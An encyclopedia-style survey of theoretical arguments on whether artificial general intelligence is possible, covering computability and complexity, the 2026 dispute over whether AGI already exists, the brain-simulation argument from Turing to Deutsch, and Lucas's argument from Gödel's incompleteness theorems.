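# Theories of whether artificial general intelligence is possible

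## What a theory of whether AGI is possible would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Theories of whether such a machine is possible draw on mathematical logic, the theory of computation, statistics, neuroscience, physics and the philosophy of mind. Some theorists try to show that nothing prevents AGI, while others try to show that it can never exist or that current methods will never produce it.

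None of these theories predicts by itself that people will build AGI or that they will fail. The theorems rest on assumptions, such as that brains are a certain kind of physical system or that a famous unproved conjecture is true. They also differ in what they prove. A proof that some computer could imitate a brain gives no estimate of how large the computer would have to be, and a proof that one training method fails on one class of problems doesn't show that other methods would fail or that this method would fail on other problems. Telling these claims apart takes a few concepts from the theory of computation.

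### Computable, tractable and learnable

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the standard model of step-by-step computation in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its program is a finite table of rules. Given the current state and the scanned symbol, the rules determine whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of Turing's first examples has four states and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end.

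Turing then showed how to write any machine's table as a string of letters and put that string on the tape of another machine. The second machine looks up the rule that applies, works out the next configuration of the first machine, writes it down and repeats. This allows one fixed machine, the universal machine, to carry out the computation of any other.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it in a finite number of steps. The definition sets no limit on tape or time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, this makes negative results very strong and positive ones rather weak. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no computer that fits the model can solve it either. But some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

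The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input.

1. Suppose a program H always answers this question correctly.
2. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs for ever".
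3. Give D its own text. If D stops, H's answer was that it would not. If D runs for ever, H's answer was that it would stop.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Turing's own 1936 problem was slightly different. His machines were supposed to print digits for ever, and he proved that no general process can pick out the ones that do. Both results rule out a single method that is right about every program, but not methods that are right about a great many of them.

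Computable problems differ enormously in how much computation they need. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that for most problems people want to solve, this amount is the main question. If one program needs n² steps for a problem of size n and another needs 2ⁿ, then for n = 100 the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and intractable if that number grows exponentially. This convention works well in practice, though Aaronson concedes that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps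 would be more practical than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Many claims of intractability also rest on a conjecture, P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a power of n. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as one checks a finished Sudoku. Most specialists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which makes a stronger assumption about how slow the hardest NP problems must be.

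A solution is learnable if a practical amount of data and computation is enough to find it. A good program can exist without being learnable.

### Three questions about feasibility

"Is AGI possible?" can mean at least three things. AGI is feasible in principle if no law of logic or physics rules it out, however much time and resources it would take. It is feasible in practice if people could supply the time, energy, data and computation it needs. The question can also mean whether a given method, such as training a neural network on text, will produce AGI.

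A thought experiment in Aaronson's essay shows that a machine can be possible in principle but impossible to build. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other has a mind. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length and a suitable next reply to each. The table is finite, so a computer that looked up its replies there would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Computability theory therefore does not rule out passing the test. But nobody could build the table, because it would have around 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries, and cosmological considerations limit any observable process to about 10¹²² bits.

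Even if a computer could run AGI in practice, there may be no workable method for building it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for human conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then run a mind with modest resources, but no programmer or training run would ever find the code.

The failure of one method does not show that other methods will fail. An n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones, cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, but that limit comes from how n-gram models work, and a pocket calculator can add. A theory showing that AGI is impossible in principle, or a method that demonstrably works, would settle all three questions, while any result short of these would leave them at least partly open.

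### What kind of proof a sceptic would need

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known doubts about language models. It takes "human-level language generation" as the ability in dispute and distinguishes five claims about it, each of which would need a different kind of support.

| Claim | What the sceptic asserts | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
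| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce human-level language | An exact definition of the task, and a proof that a machine able to do it could also solve a problem known to be uncomputable |
| Intractable | A Turing machine could do it, but only at a cost nobody can meet | A minimum cost for every possible program, on the cases people actually meet as well as the worst ones |
| Unlearnable | An affordable program exists, but a language model cannot acquire it from a feasible amount of data | A minimum amount of data or computation for this task and this way of learning |
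| Not representable | No setting of the model's internal numbers yields human-level language | A theorem about the model's architecture |
| Category error | Producing language is not a computation at all | A philosophical argument, since the claim resists mathematical form |

Guerzhoy further divides claims of uncomputability and intractability into definite claims that language *is* out of reach, which need a proof, and hedged claims that it *may be*, which are conjectures. He classes Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not "originate anything" as a definite claim of uncomputability. He classes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what a new event leaves unchanged, as a hedged claim of intractability, because Fodor did not maintain that people always solve the problem exactly.

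Guerzhoy classifies a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments as claims about learnability. One is the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough network could represent a world model, so the remaining doubt is whether training on text will produce one.

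Claims of this sort can be tested, and some have failed. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". It answered incorrectly, and they argued that the task was probably beyond any model trained on text alone. Its successor, GPT-3, did the task correctly. Guerzhoy leaves open whether GPT-3 had learned something like a world model or whether scale was enough.

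Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can state mathematically are far from proof. Usually the cognitive science is too undeveloped to define the task, or the known results cover only the hardest cases. A 2024 argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues includes a proof, but as he reads it, the proof shows that some functions are unlearnable and leaves open whether human-level language is one of them.

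Guerzhoy also warns against relying on P ≠ NP here. Anyone who thinks that people are physical systems must accept that a physical process on Earth produced speakers of language. If producing them is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or humanity is an exponentially unlikely accident, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler response is to drop the claim that the task is intractable. It is also unclear how far the concept of intractability applies. It describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and Aaronson points out that the Turing test may have no sensible extension to conversations of unlimited length, because human conversational capacity is finite.

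### The target decides the answer

Whether any of these proofs would matter for AGI depends on what AGI has to do. Genewein and colleagues use the term to mean a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. People already meet that standard, so an impossibility proof would have to identify something brains do that machines cannot.

Performance across all computable tasks, which the Legg–Hutter score measures, is a much broader target. The agent that would maximise the score is uncomputable, so real machines can only approach it. Perfect performance on every problem is impossible because no algorithm can solve the halting problem, and no person comes near it either. An argument that rules out a perfect problem-solver does not rule out AGI, because AGI does not require perfection. Genewein and colleagues describe even superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

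Definitions also differ in what a machine must achieve to count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differences among them. Some definitions require a machine to do most human professions as well as a typical worker. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They reject economic measures, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

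Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on graded levels of capability, psychological test batteries or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used sources from 2024 and 2025. Systems have improved a good deal since then, so the individual verdicts may be out of date, but the definitions will still measure different things however much systems improve.

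### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They used a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and said that machines should face the same test as people. People infer a colleague's general intelligence from what she says and does, without inspecting her brain.

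Erika Johnson, in an account for the university, describes the tiers of evidence the four used. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The four hold that leading models meet both tiers. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it. They also do not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking.

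Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus gave the sharpest reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that high test scores are poor evidence of flexibility, particularly when developers train models on the tests or close copies of them. They cite medical models that kept answering correctly with essential inputs missing but faltered when the questions changed slightly. In another experiment, on the reliability of news sources, models often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident where people held back for lack of evidence. They also accuse Chen's group of lowering a standard that used to include robustness and transfer to new situations.

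Part of this case is already dated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematics as the recombination of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but Genewein and colleagues can point to an AI-built proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that includes an external force. Yet Genewein and colleagues still regard current models as "not yet general enough", even though their definition is similar to the San Diego group's, so agreeing on a definition evidently does not settle how much breadth is enough.

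Philosophers raised other difficulties in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the *Nature* authors define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require control of a body. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. The *Nature* authors argue that an Oracle of Delphi who was always right but spoke only when asked would still count as intelligent. Conner found this argument much too quick. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and objects more to the question than to the answer.

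Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone can never be the criterion for intelligence, because a big enough lookup table would give all the right answers without being at all intelligent. He thinks this holds even though the table would not fit in the universe. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what a system does. Maudlin may well be right about the word "intelligent", but a definition of AGI by performance concerns only whether anyone can build a machine that passes the test. Aaronson separates that question from whether such a machine has a mind.

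If Chen and his colleagues are right, AGI on that definition already exists, and a working system built by a known method shows that AGI is possible by that method, and therefore in practice and in principle. If they are wrong because current models are too brittle, we can't conclude anything about what later models can do. Conner's condition would be a stronger objection if it held, because he takes it to rule out language models in principle, though not every other kind of machine. Guerzhoy thinks that if a human-level language system is ever built, it will probably come before a formal proof that one is possible.

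## Universal computation and the argument that a brain can be simulated (from 1936)

The oldest theoretical case for AGI starts from Turing's universal machine. If one machine can run any program, and if some program reproduces what a brain does, then that machine can do what a brain does. Turing proved the first premise in 1936. The second came later, from work on neurons and on physics, and it still rests partly on a conjecture.

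### The human calculator

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rule, often for a living. Turing asked what such a person can do when working out a number, and broke the work into its simplest steps. The calculator writes symbols on squared paper, which can be treated as one long row of squares. The number of different symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The calculator can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The number of "states of mind" that matter is also finite, because otherwise the calculator would confuse some of them.

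Each step then depends only on the symbols in view and the present state of mind. A machine with one internal configuration for each state of mind can do the same computation, and the universal machine can simulate any such machine.

Turing had another version of the argument for readers who distrusted talk of mental states. In it, the person calculating does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, so he must leave himself a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it consists of symbols like any others.

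The American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed an equivalent definition in the same year. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity. Turing did not think he had proved it, and called his arguments appeals to intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he outlined a proof that the thesis is true if his description of a person calculating is correct. The logician Kurt Gödel admired Turing's analysis but later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

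The thesis covers people only while they follow rules, so it does not imply that a computer can do everything a person can do. In 1948 Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine".

### Neurons as logic

The first mathematical link between these machines and the brain came seven years after Turing's paper, in McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They replaced real nerve cells with simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent. A neuron fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs were active one time step earlier and no inhibitory input is active. The wiring between neurons never changes.

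Neurons of this kind compute logical functions. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, computes "A and B" if it needs both to be active, and "A or B" if it needs only one. If A is excitatory and B is inhibitory, the neuron computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that the behaviour of every network without loops can be described by a formula built from these functions and time delays, and that for every such formula there is a network that behaves as it specifies.

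Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays there feels cold. Let N₁(t) mean that the heat receptor fires at time t, and N₂(t) that the cold receptor does. Two more neurons, N₃ for felt heat and N₄ for felt cold, produce the illusion:

- N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]
- N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

A single pulse from the cold receptor sets off N₃ three steps later. It never sets off N₄, which needs two pulses in a row.

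A pulse can circulate indefinitely in a network with loops, which gives the network a memory. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network with a tape and the means to read and write on it can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. They did show that loops can have the same effect as synapses (the junctions between neurons) that change with learning, so the fixed wiring is less of a restriction than it looks.

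These results concern idealised neurons. McCulloch and Pitts warned that they did not consider the formal equivalence a factual explanation. They believed that continuous electrical and chemical changes, which the model leaves out, make real neurons more or less excitable. Their theorems therefore show that very simple brain-like parts are enough for logic and, with a tape, for computation in general, but not that a real brain does nothing more.

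### Turing's conclusion in 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used universality to narrow the question of whether machines can think. What he called discrete-state machines jump from one definite state to another. A finite table describes such a machine completely, so a digital computer with enough storage and speed can follow the table and mimic the machine. An interrogator who exchanged typed messages with both could not tell them apart. Turing therefore did not need to consider every possible design, because if any discrete-state machine could pass for a person, a single digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could too.

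This reasoning does not depend on what the machine is made of. Turing thought it a superstition to attach importance to computers and nervous systems both being electrical, because Babbage's planned engine was entirely mechanical.

Turing's argument from universality does not assume that the brain is a discrete-state machine. He wrote that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. For a light switch, the positions between on and off hardly matter. In other systems, tiny differences can have large effects. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

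Turing conjectured that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 passed that mark in 2025, about 25 years later than he expected.

### From people to physics

To apply to real brains, the argument needs the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical process. Church and Turing made a different claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that their arguments give no support to this one. Several mathematicians defined calculation in different ways that turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence about what people can calculate by following rules but not about what physical systems can do.

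Logic alone cannot establish the physical thesis either. A Turing machine that spent one minute on its first step, half a minute on the second, a quarter of a minute on the third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. It could solve the halting problem for a given program by writing 0, running the program, and changing the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. After two minutes, the answer would be on the tape. Nothing in this description is contradictory, so if nobody can build such a machine, the reason lies in physics.

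In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy tried to derive a limit on what machines can calculate, starting from physical assumptions. He considered deterministic machines with discrete states, and assumed that their parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of kinds, that signals have a maximum speed, and that each part responds only to its immediate surroundings. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever such a device can, even if many of the device's parts work at once.

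Gandy's result does not cover analogue machines, whose states vary continuously, and it does not show that every real discrete machine satisfies his assumptions. The encyclopedia describes a possible exception, the relativistic computer proposed by István Németi and his colleagues, which nobody has built. It would use gravity's effect on the passage of time to compute something no Turing machine can, and its inventors consider it compatible with accepted physics.

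In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed the broader principle that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. He regarded this as a principle of physics, comparable to the conservation of energy, which evidence could support or undermine.

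He needed a quantum computer because he required the simulation to be perfect. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so even a pendulum has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs, and no Turing machine can match it exactly. Classical physics is also false, and measurements on separated parts of a quantum system can show correlations that no classical system reproduces.

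Deutsch therefore described a machine whose memory consists of two-state quantum units, now called qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He showed that the ordinary Turing operations and eight additional ones, each acting on a single qubit, are enough to approximate any change in a finite set of qubits to any desired accuracy. To move from approximation to perfect simulation, he used the fact that no real system is completely isolated. Outside disturbances slightly blur a system's behaviour, and a random mixture of programs can reproduce the blurred behaviour exactly.

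This quantum computer can compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of each of the quantum computer's possible outcomes by multiplying matrices, although each extra qubit doubles the number of rows and columns.

AGI does not require perfect simulation, so the relevant version of the physical thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The encyclopedia calls this the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because the physicist Stephen Wolfram put forward a similar idea in 1985, and describes it as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard three-dimensional wave equation can produce uncomputable behaviour from computable starting conditions. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

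Toby Cubitt and his colleagues later proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain class of quantum models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. The models are somewhat artificial. The result also doesn't rule out simulating such materials, since a universal machine can run any program step by step even though no program can always predict whether another will stop.

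### The argument in full

Deutsch applied the universality of computation to AGI in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wants, given enough time and memory.

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory.
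3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would behave as a brain does.
4. A machine that behaves as a typical person's brain does would be an AGI.
5. Therefore AGI is feasible in principle.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but some premises are more secure than others. Biology and physics very strongly support the premise that a brain is a finite physical system, though someone who believes that thought needs an immaterial soul will reject it. The premise that a machine with a typical person's abilities is an AGI is true by definition.

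A brain constantly exchanges signals with a body and its surroundings, so the computer would need a real or simulated source of those signals for the simulation to behave as a brain does. Small errors might also grow, as in Turing's avalanche, until the simulation no longer did what the original brain would have done. But AGI does not require predicting exactly what one person would do. Someone who slept slightly worse last night will say different things today and be no less intelligent. If the errors are no bigger than the random disturbances that brains already tolerate, the simulation should be as capable as the original.

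The conjecture is that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. The argument needs only the narrower claim that a computer can simulate brains, or the aspects of brains that produce intelligent behaviour, so it would not matter if some other physical system were uncomputable.

### What finiteness gives

Physics seems to limit how much there could be to simulate. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold only a finite amount of information:

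I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A mass m has the energy mc², so the limit becomes 2πcRm / (ħ ln 2). For a brain of 1.5 kg, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 cm, this gives:

I ≤ (2π × 3.00 × 10⁸ × 0.067 × 1.5) / (1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

The shape matters little, since a radius of 10 cm would raise the figure to only 3.9 × 10⁴². Deutsch's 1985 paper uses a looser limit, based on surface area instead of energy, which gives roughly 10⁶⁸ bits for the smaller sphere. Both limits rest on theoretical reasoning connected with black holes, and neither is an estimate of what a brain remembers. For comparison, the entropy of 1.5 kg of water at room temperature, or the information needed to specify its exact microscopic state, is only about 6 × 10²⁶ bits.

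If the bound holds, a brain has at most 2 to the power 2.6 × 10⁴² distinguishable states, so a finite table could list them all and give the probability of passing from each to any other under each distinguishable input. Such a table would exist even if no general rule could generate its entries. An ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could look up the entries and follow the table to any chosen accuracy.

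But a finite description is not a usable program, because the table of brain states, like Aaronson's table of conversations, would be far too large to build. A quantum computer could represent the brain's state with about 2.6 × 10⁴² qubits instead of a table of all the possible states, but someone would still have to know what program to run. A practical program would have to ignore almost everything about the brain's molecules and keep whatever matters for thought, and the Bekenstein bound doesn't help identify what that is.

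Deutsch did not claim to know either. In the Oxford Martin School essay he wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades because it lacked a philosophical understanding of how people create new explanations. He thought a single idea might be missing, since humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. His judgment about progress predates large language models. His DNA argument is also weaker than it looks, because those differences work only in combination with everything else that builds an ape's brain, and nobody had a program for that.

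### If physics is not computable

A sceptic can reject the conjecture that computers can simulate every finite physical system. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate. For this to rule out AGI on a computer, nature would have to contain uncomputable processes, brains would have to use them, and ordinary intelligent behaviour would have to depend on that use. So far there is no accepted evidence for any of the three. Even if all three were true, the program could still exist as a finite table if the Bekenstein bound is right, though uncomputable laws could make it impossible to find.

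Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that cognition is uncomputable. No such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI could not succeed, though he does not claim that it will.

Uncomputable physics might not rule out artificial intelligence on other kinds of machine. Deutsch pointed out in 1985 that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers who understood the physics might then build such a system into a machine.

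### Slow simulations and missing equations

A simulation might also be too slow to be practical. The argument doesn't show that AGI is feasible in practice, because none of its premises limits the time required. A limit would need a stronger conjecture, the extended Church–Turing thesis. In one common form, the thesis is that if any device computes a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time Tᵏ for some fixed k. Quantum computers may be counterexamples. If brains relied on quantum computation, an ordinary computer might need exponentially longer to imitate them. In his 2012 essay, however, Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in the field did not find quantum computation a plausible explanation of human abilities.

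Brains work in real time inside a skull, which is evidence that intelligence need not require vast physical resources. Simulating a brain on a chip may still take a lot of computation. The amount depends on whether the simulation must follow molecules or only neurons and their connections, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

The most recent objection to the argument, in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concerns what anyone could know about a brain. They consider a quantum version of the argument. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) takes an isolated system from its present state to its state after a time t. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energies and interactions of everything in the system. Applying the formula to a brain would require writing down H and measuring the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting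 particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, which nobody can do. Landgrebe and Smith also object that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture and that modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature. They conclude that the argument "establishes nothing" against their view that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the measurements, but the argument claims only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could obtain it by scanning a brain particle by particle. They accept that the mind is material and that simulation in principle is compatible with their position. Because they hold instead that people can never obtain the necessary models, their case against AGI has to rest on their separate argument about complex systems. AGI also doesn't need the exact state of any particular brain. Healthy people's brains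 all work despite their differences, and evolution produced them without any measurements.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, one whose average along a single history differs from its average over all possible histories, and so would not be a model that predicts an open, changing environment. That is true, but a human brain is not such a model either. People deal with situations they could not have predicted, and Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as this ability to respond suitably without preparation. A simulated brain would have the same ability if it received new input from the world, instead of replaying a recorded past, and behaved as the original would.

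### Behaviour and experience

Many cognitive tasks produce information, which a simulation can produce too. A sceptic may doubt that a simulated brain thinks, because a simulated stomach digests no food, but that comparison fails for these tasks. Rapaport gives the example of a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach, which really does write music, whether good or bad. Similarly, a correct proof is still a proof if a simulated mathematician produces it, and a robot arm controlled by a simulated brain moves real objects.

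The four premises do not show that a machine that did everything a person does would feel anything. The philosopher John Searle, a prominent critic of the idea that running a program is enough for a mind, still thought it "demonstrably" true that a digital computer could simulate the brain's operations. These two views are consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was wrong to derive the second from Church's thesis, since it needs a claim about physics.

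Whether a simulated brain would feel anything depends on whether experience comes from a system's organisation or from its material. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, treats the idea that consciousness does not depend on the material as a hypothesis to investigate, and proposes to study how networks of communicating programs form models of themselves. Because AGI is defined by performance, its possibility does not depend on the answer, and someone who believes that only living tissue can feel pain can still accept every premise of the simulation argument.

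## Arguments from incompleteness and uncomputability (from 1961)

The simulation argument would fail if brains did something that no computer can do. In 1961 the British philosopher John Lucas argued that mathematics provides an example. He claimed that for any machine, there is a truth about whole numbers that people can recognise but the machine cannot prove. His argument relies on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

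### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check any proof in such a system, and can list all the theorems by working through the possible proofs one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

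Gödel's first theorem, in the slightly stronger form that Barkley Rosser later gave it, is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement undecided. The system proves neither the statement nor its negation. Gödel's proof constructs a sentence that is true exactly when the system, F, cannot prove it:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number.
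2. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula with another code number is a mechanical calculation, so F can express the check as a relation between numbers.
3. Let D(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the sentence that results from putting x into the formula with code x". D has a code number of its own, d. Putting d into D gives a sentence, G, which is true exactly if F has no proof of G.
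4. Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can verify this by calculation. F therefore also proves that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, and F is inconsistent.
5. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning in these steps is elementary enough to carry out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G is true". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which it can't. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

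A stronger system can often prove a truth that a weaker one cannot. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a series of increasingly strong systems. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and so on. Every system in the series still has a truth that it cannot prove.

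### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, regards a machine as a formal system in physical form. It has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so a patient observer could write its operations down as rules and its assumptions as axioms. The statements it can produce as true would then be the theorems of that system. The argument runs as follows:

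1. Suppose a certain machine is a complete model of a human mind.
2. The arithmetical statements it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence, G(F), as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
6. So the machine is not a complete model of a human mind.

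Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that endlessly and automatically adds its own Gödel sentences must follow some finite rule, and Gödel's construction applies to the system that includes that rule. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent must name one definite machine and he then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

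Lucas accepts that engineers might build a machine to imitate any particular piece of human behaviour, and denies only that one machine could imitate all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that his argument, if correct, would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people. AGI requires less, since a machine that failed only to prove its own Gödel sentence would easily qualify.

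Lucas allows that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might have a mind, but he would no longer call it a machine, because nobody could understand how it worked from how its parts worked. This leaves room for artificial minds, though a system that ran a program would still be subject to Gödel's theorem even if it were not called a machine.

### Errors, blind spots and consistency

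Turing had replied to an argument of this kind in 1950. He wrote that every machine must fail on some questions, but that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting them all. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, and that one difference proves they are not. He is right that one difference rules out exact equivalence, but human error also casts doubt on his premise that the system matching a person is consistent.

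The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert that very sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. People evidently have limits of this sort too, and this one doesn't show that Whiteley had a different kind of mind from Lucas.

The more serious difficulty, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. To go beyond what F can prove, a person must know that F is consistent, and an F that matched a person's whole mathematical ability might be as complicated as a brain.

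Even a much simpler system can be hard to judge consistent or inconsistent. Koellner's example is PA with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation would show it, and that calculation could be carried out in PA, contradicting the new axiom. The enlarged system is therefore consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote in 2018. Assuming that an idealised mind can always settle such questions means assuming that it can do something no computer can, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

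Lucas conceded that nobody has an absolute proof of consistency, but argued that people may reasonably assert their own consistency because they reject contradictions when they find them. When Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people do not say just anything, and that their contradictions are mistakes rather than settled policy.

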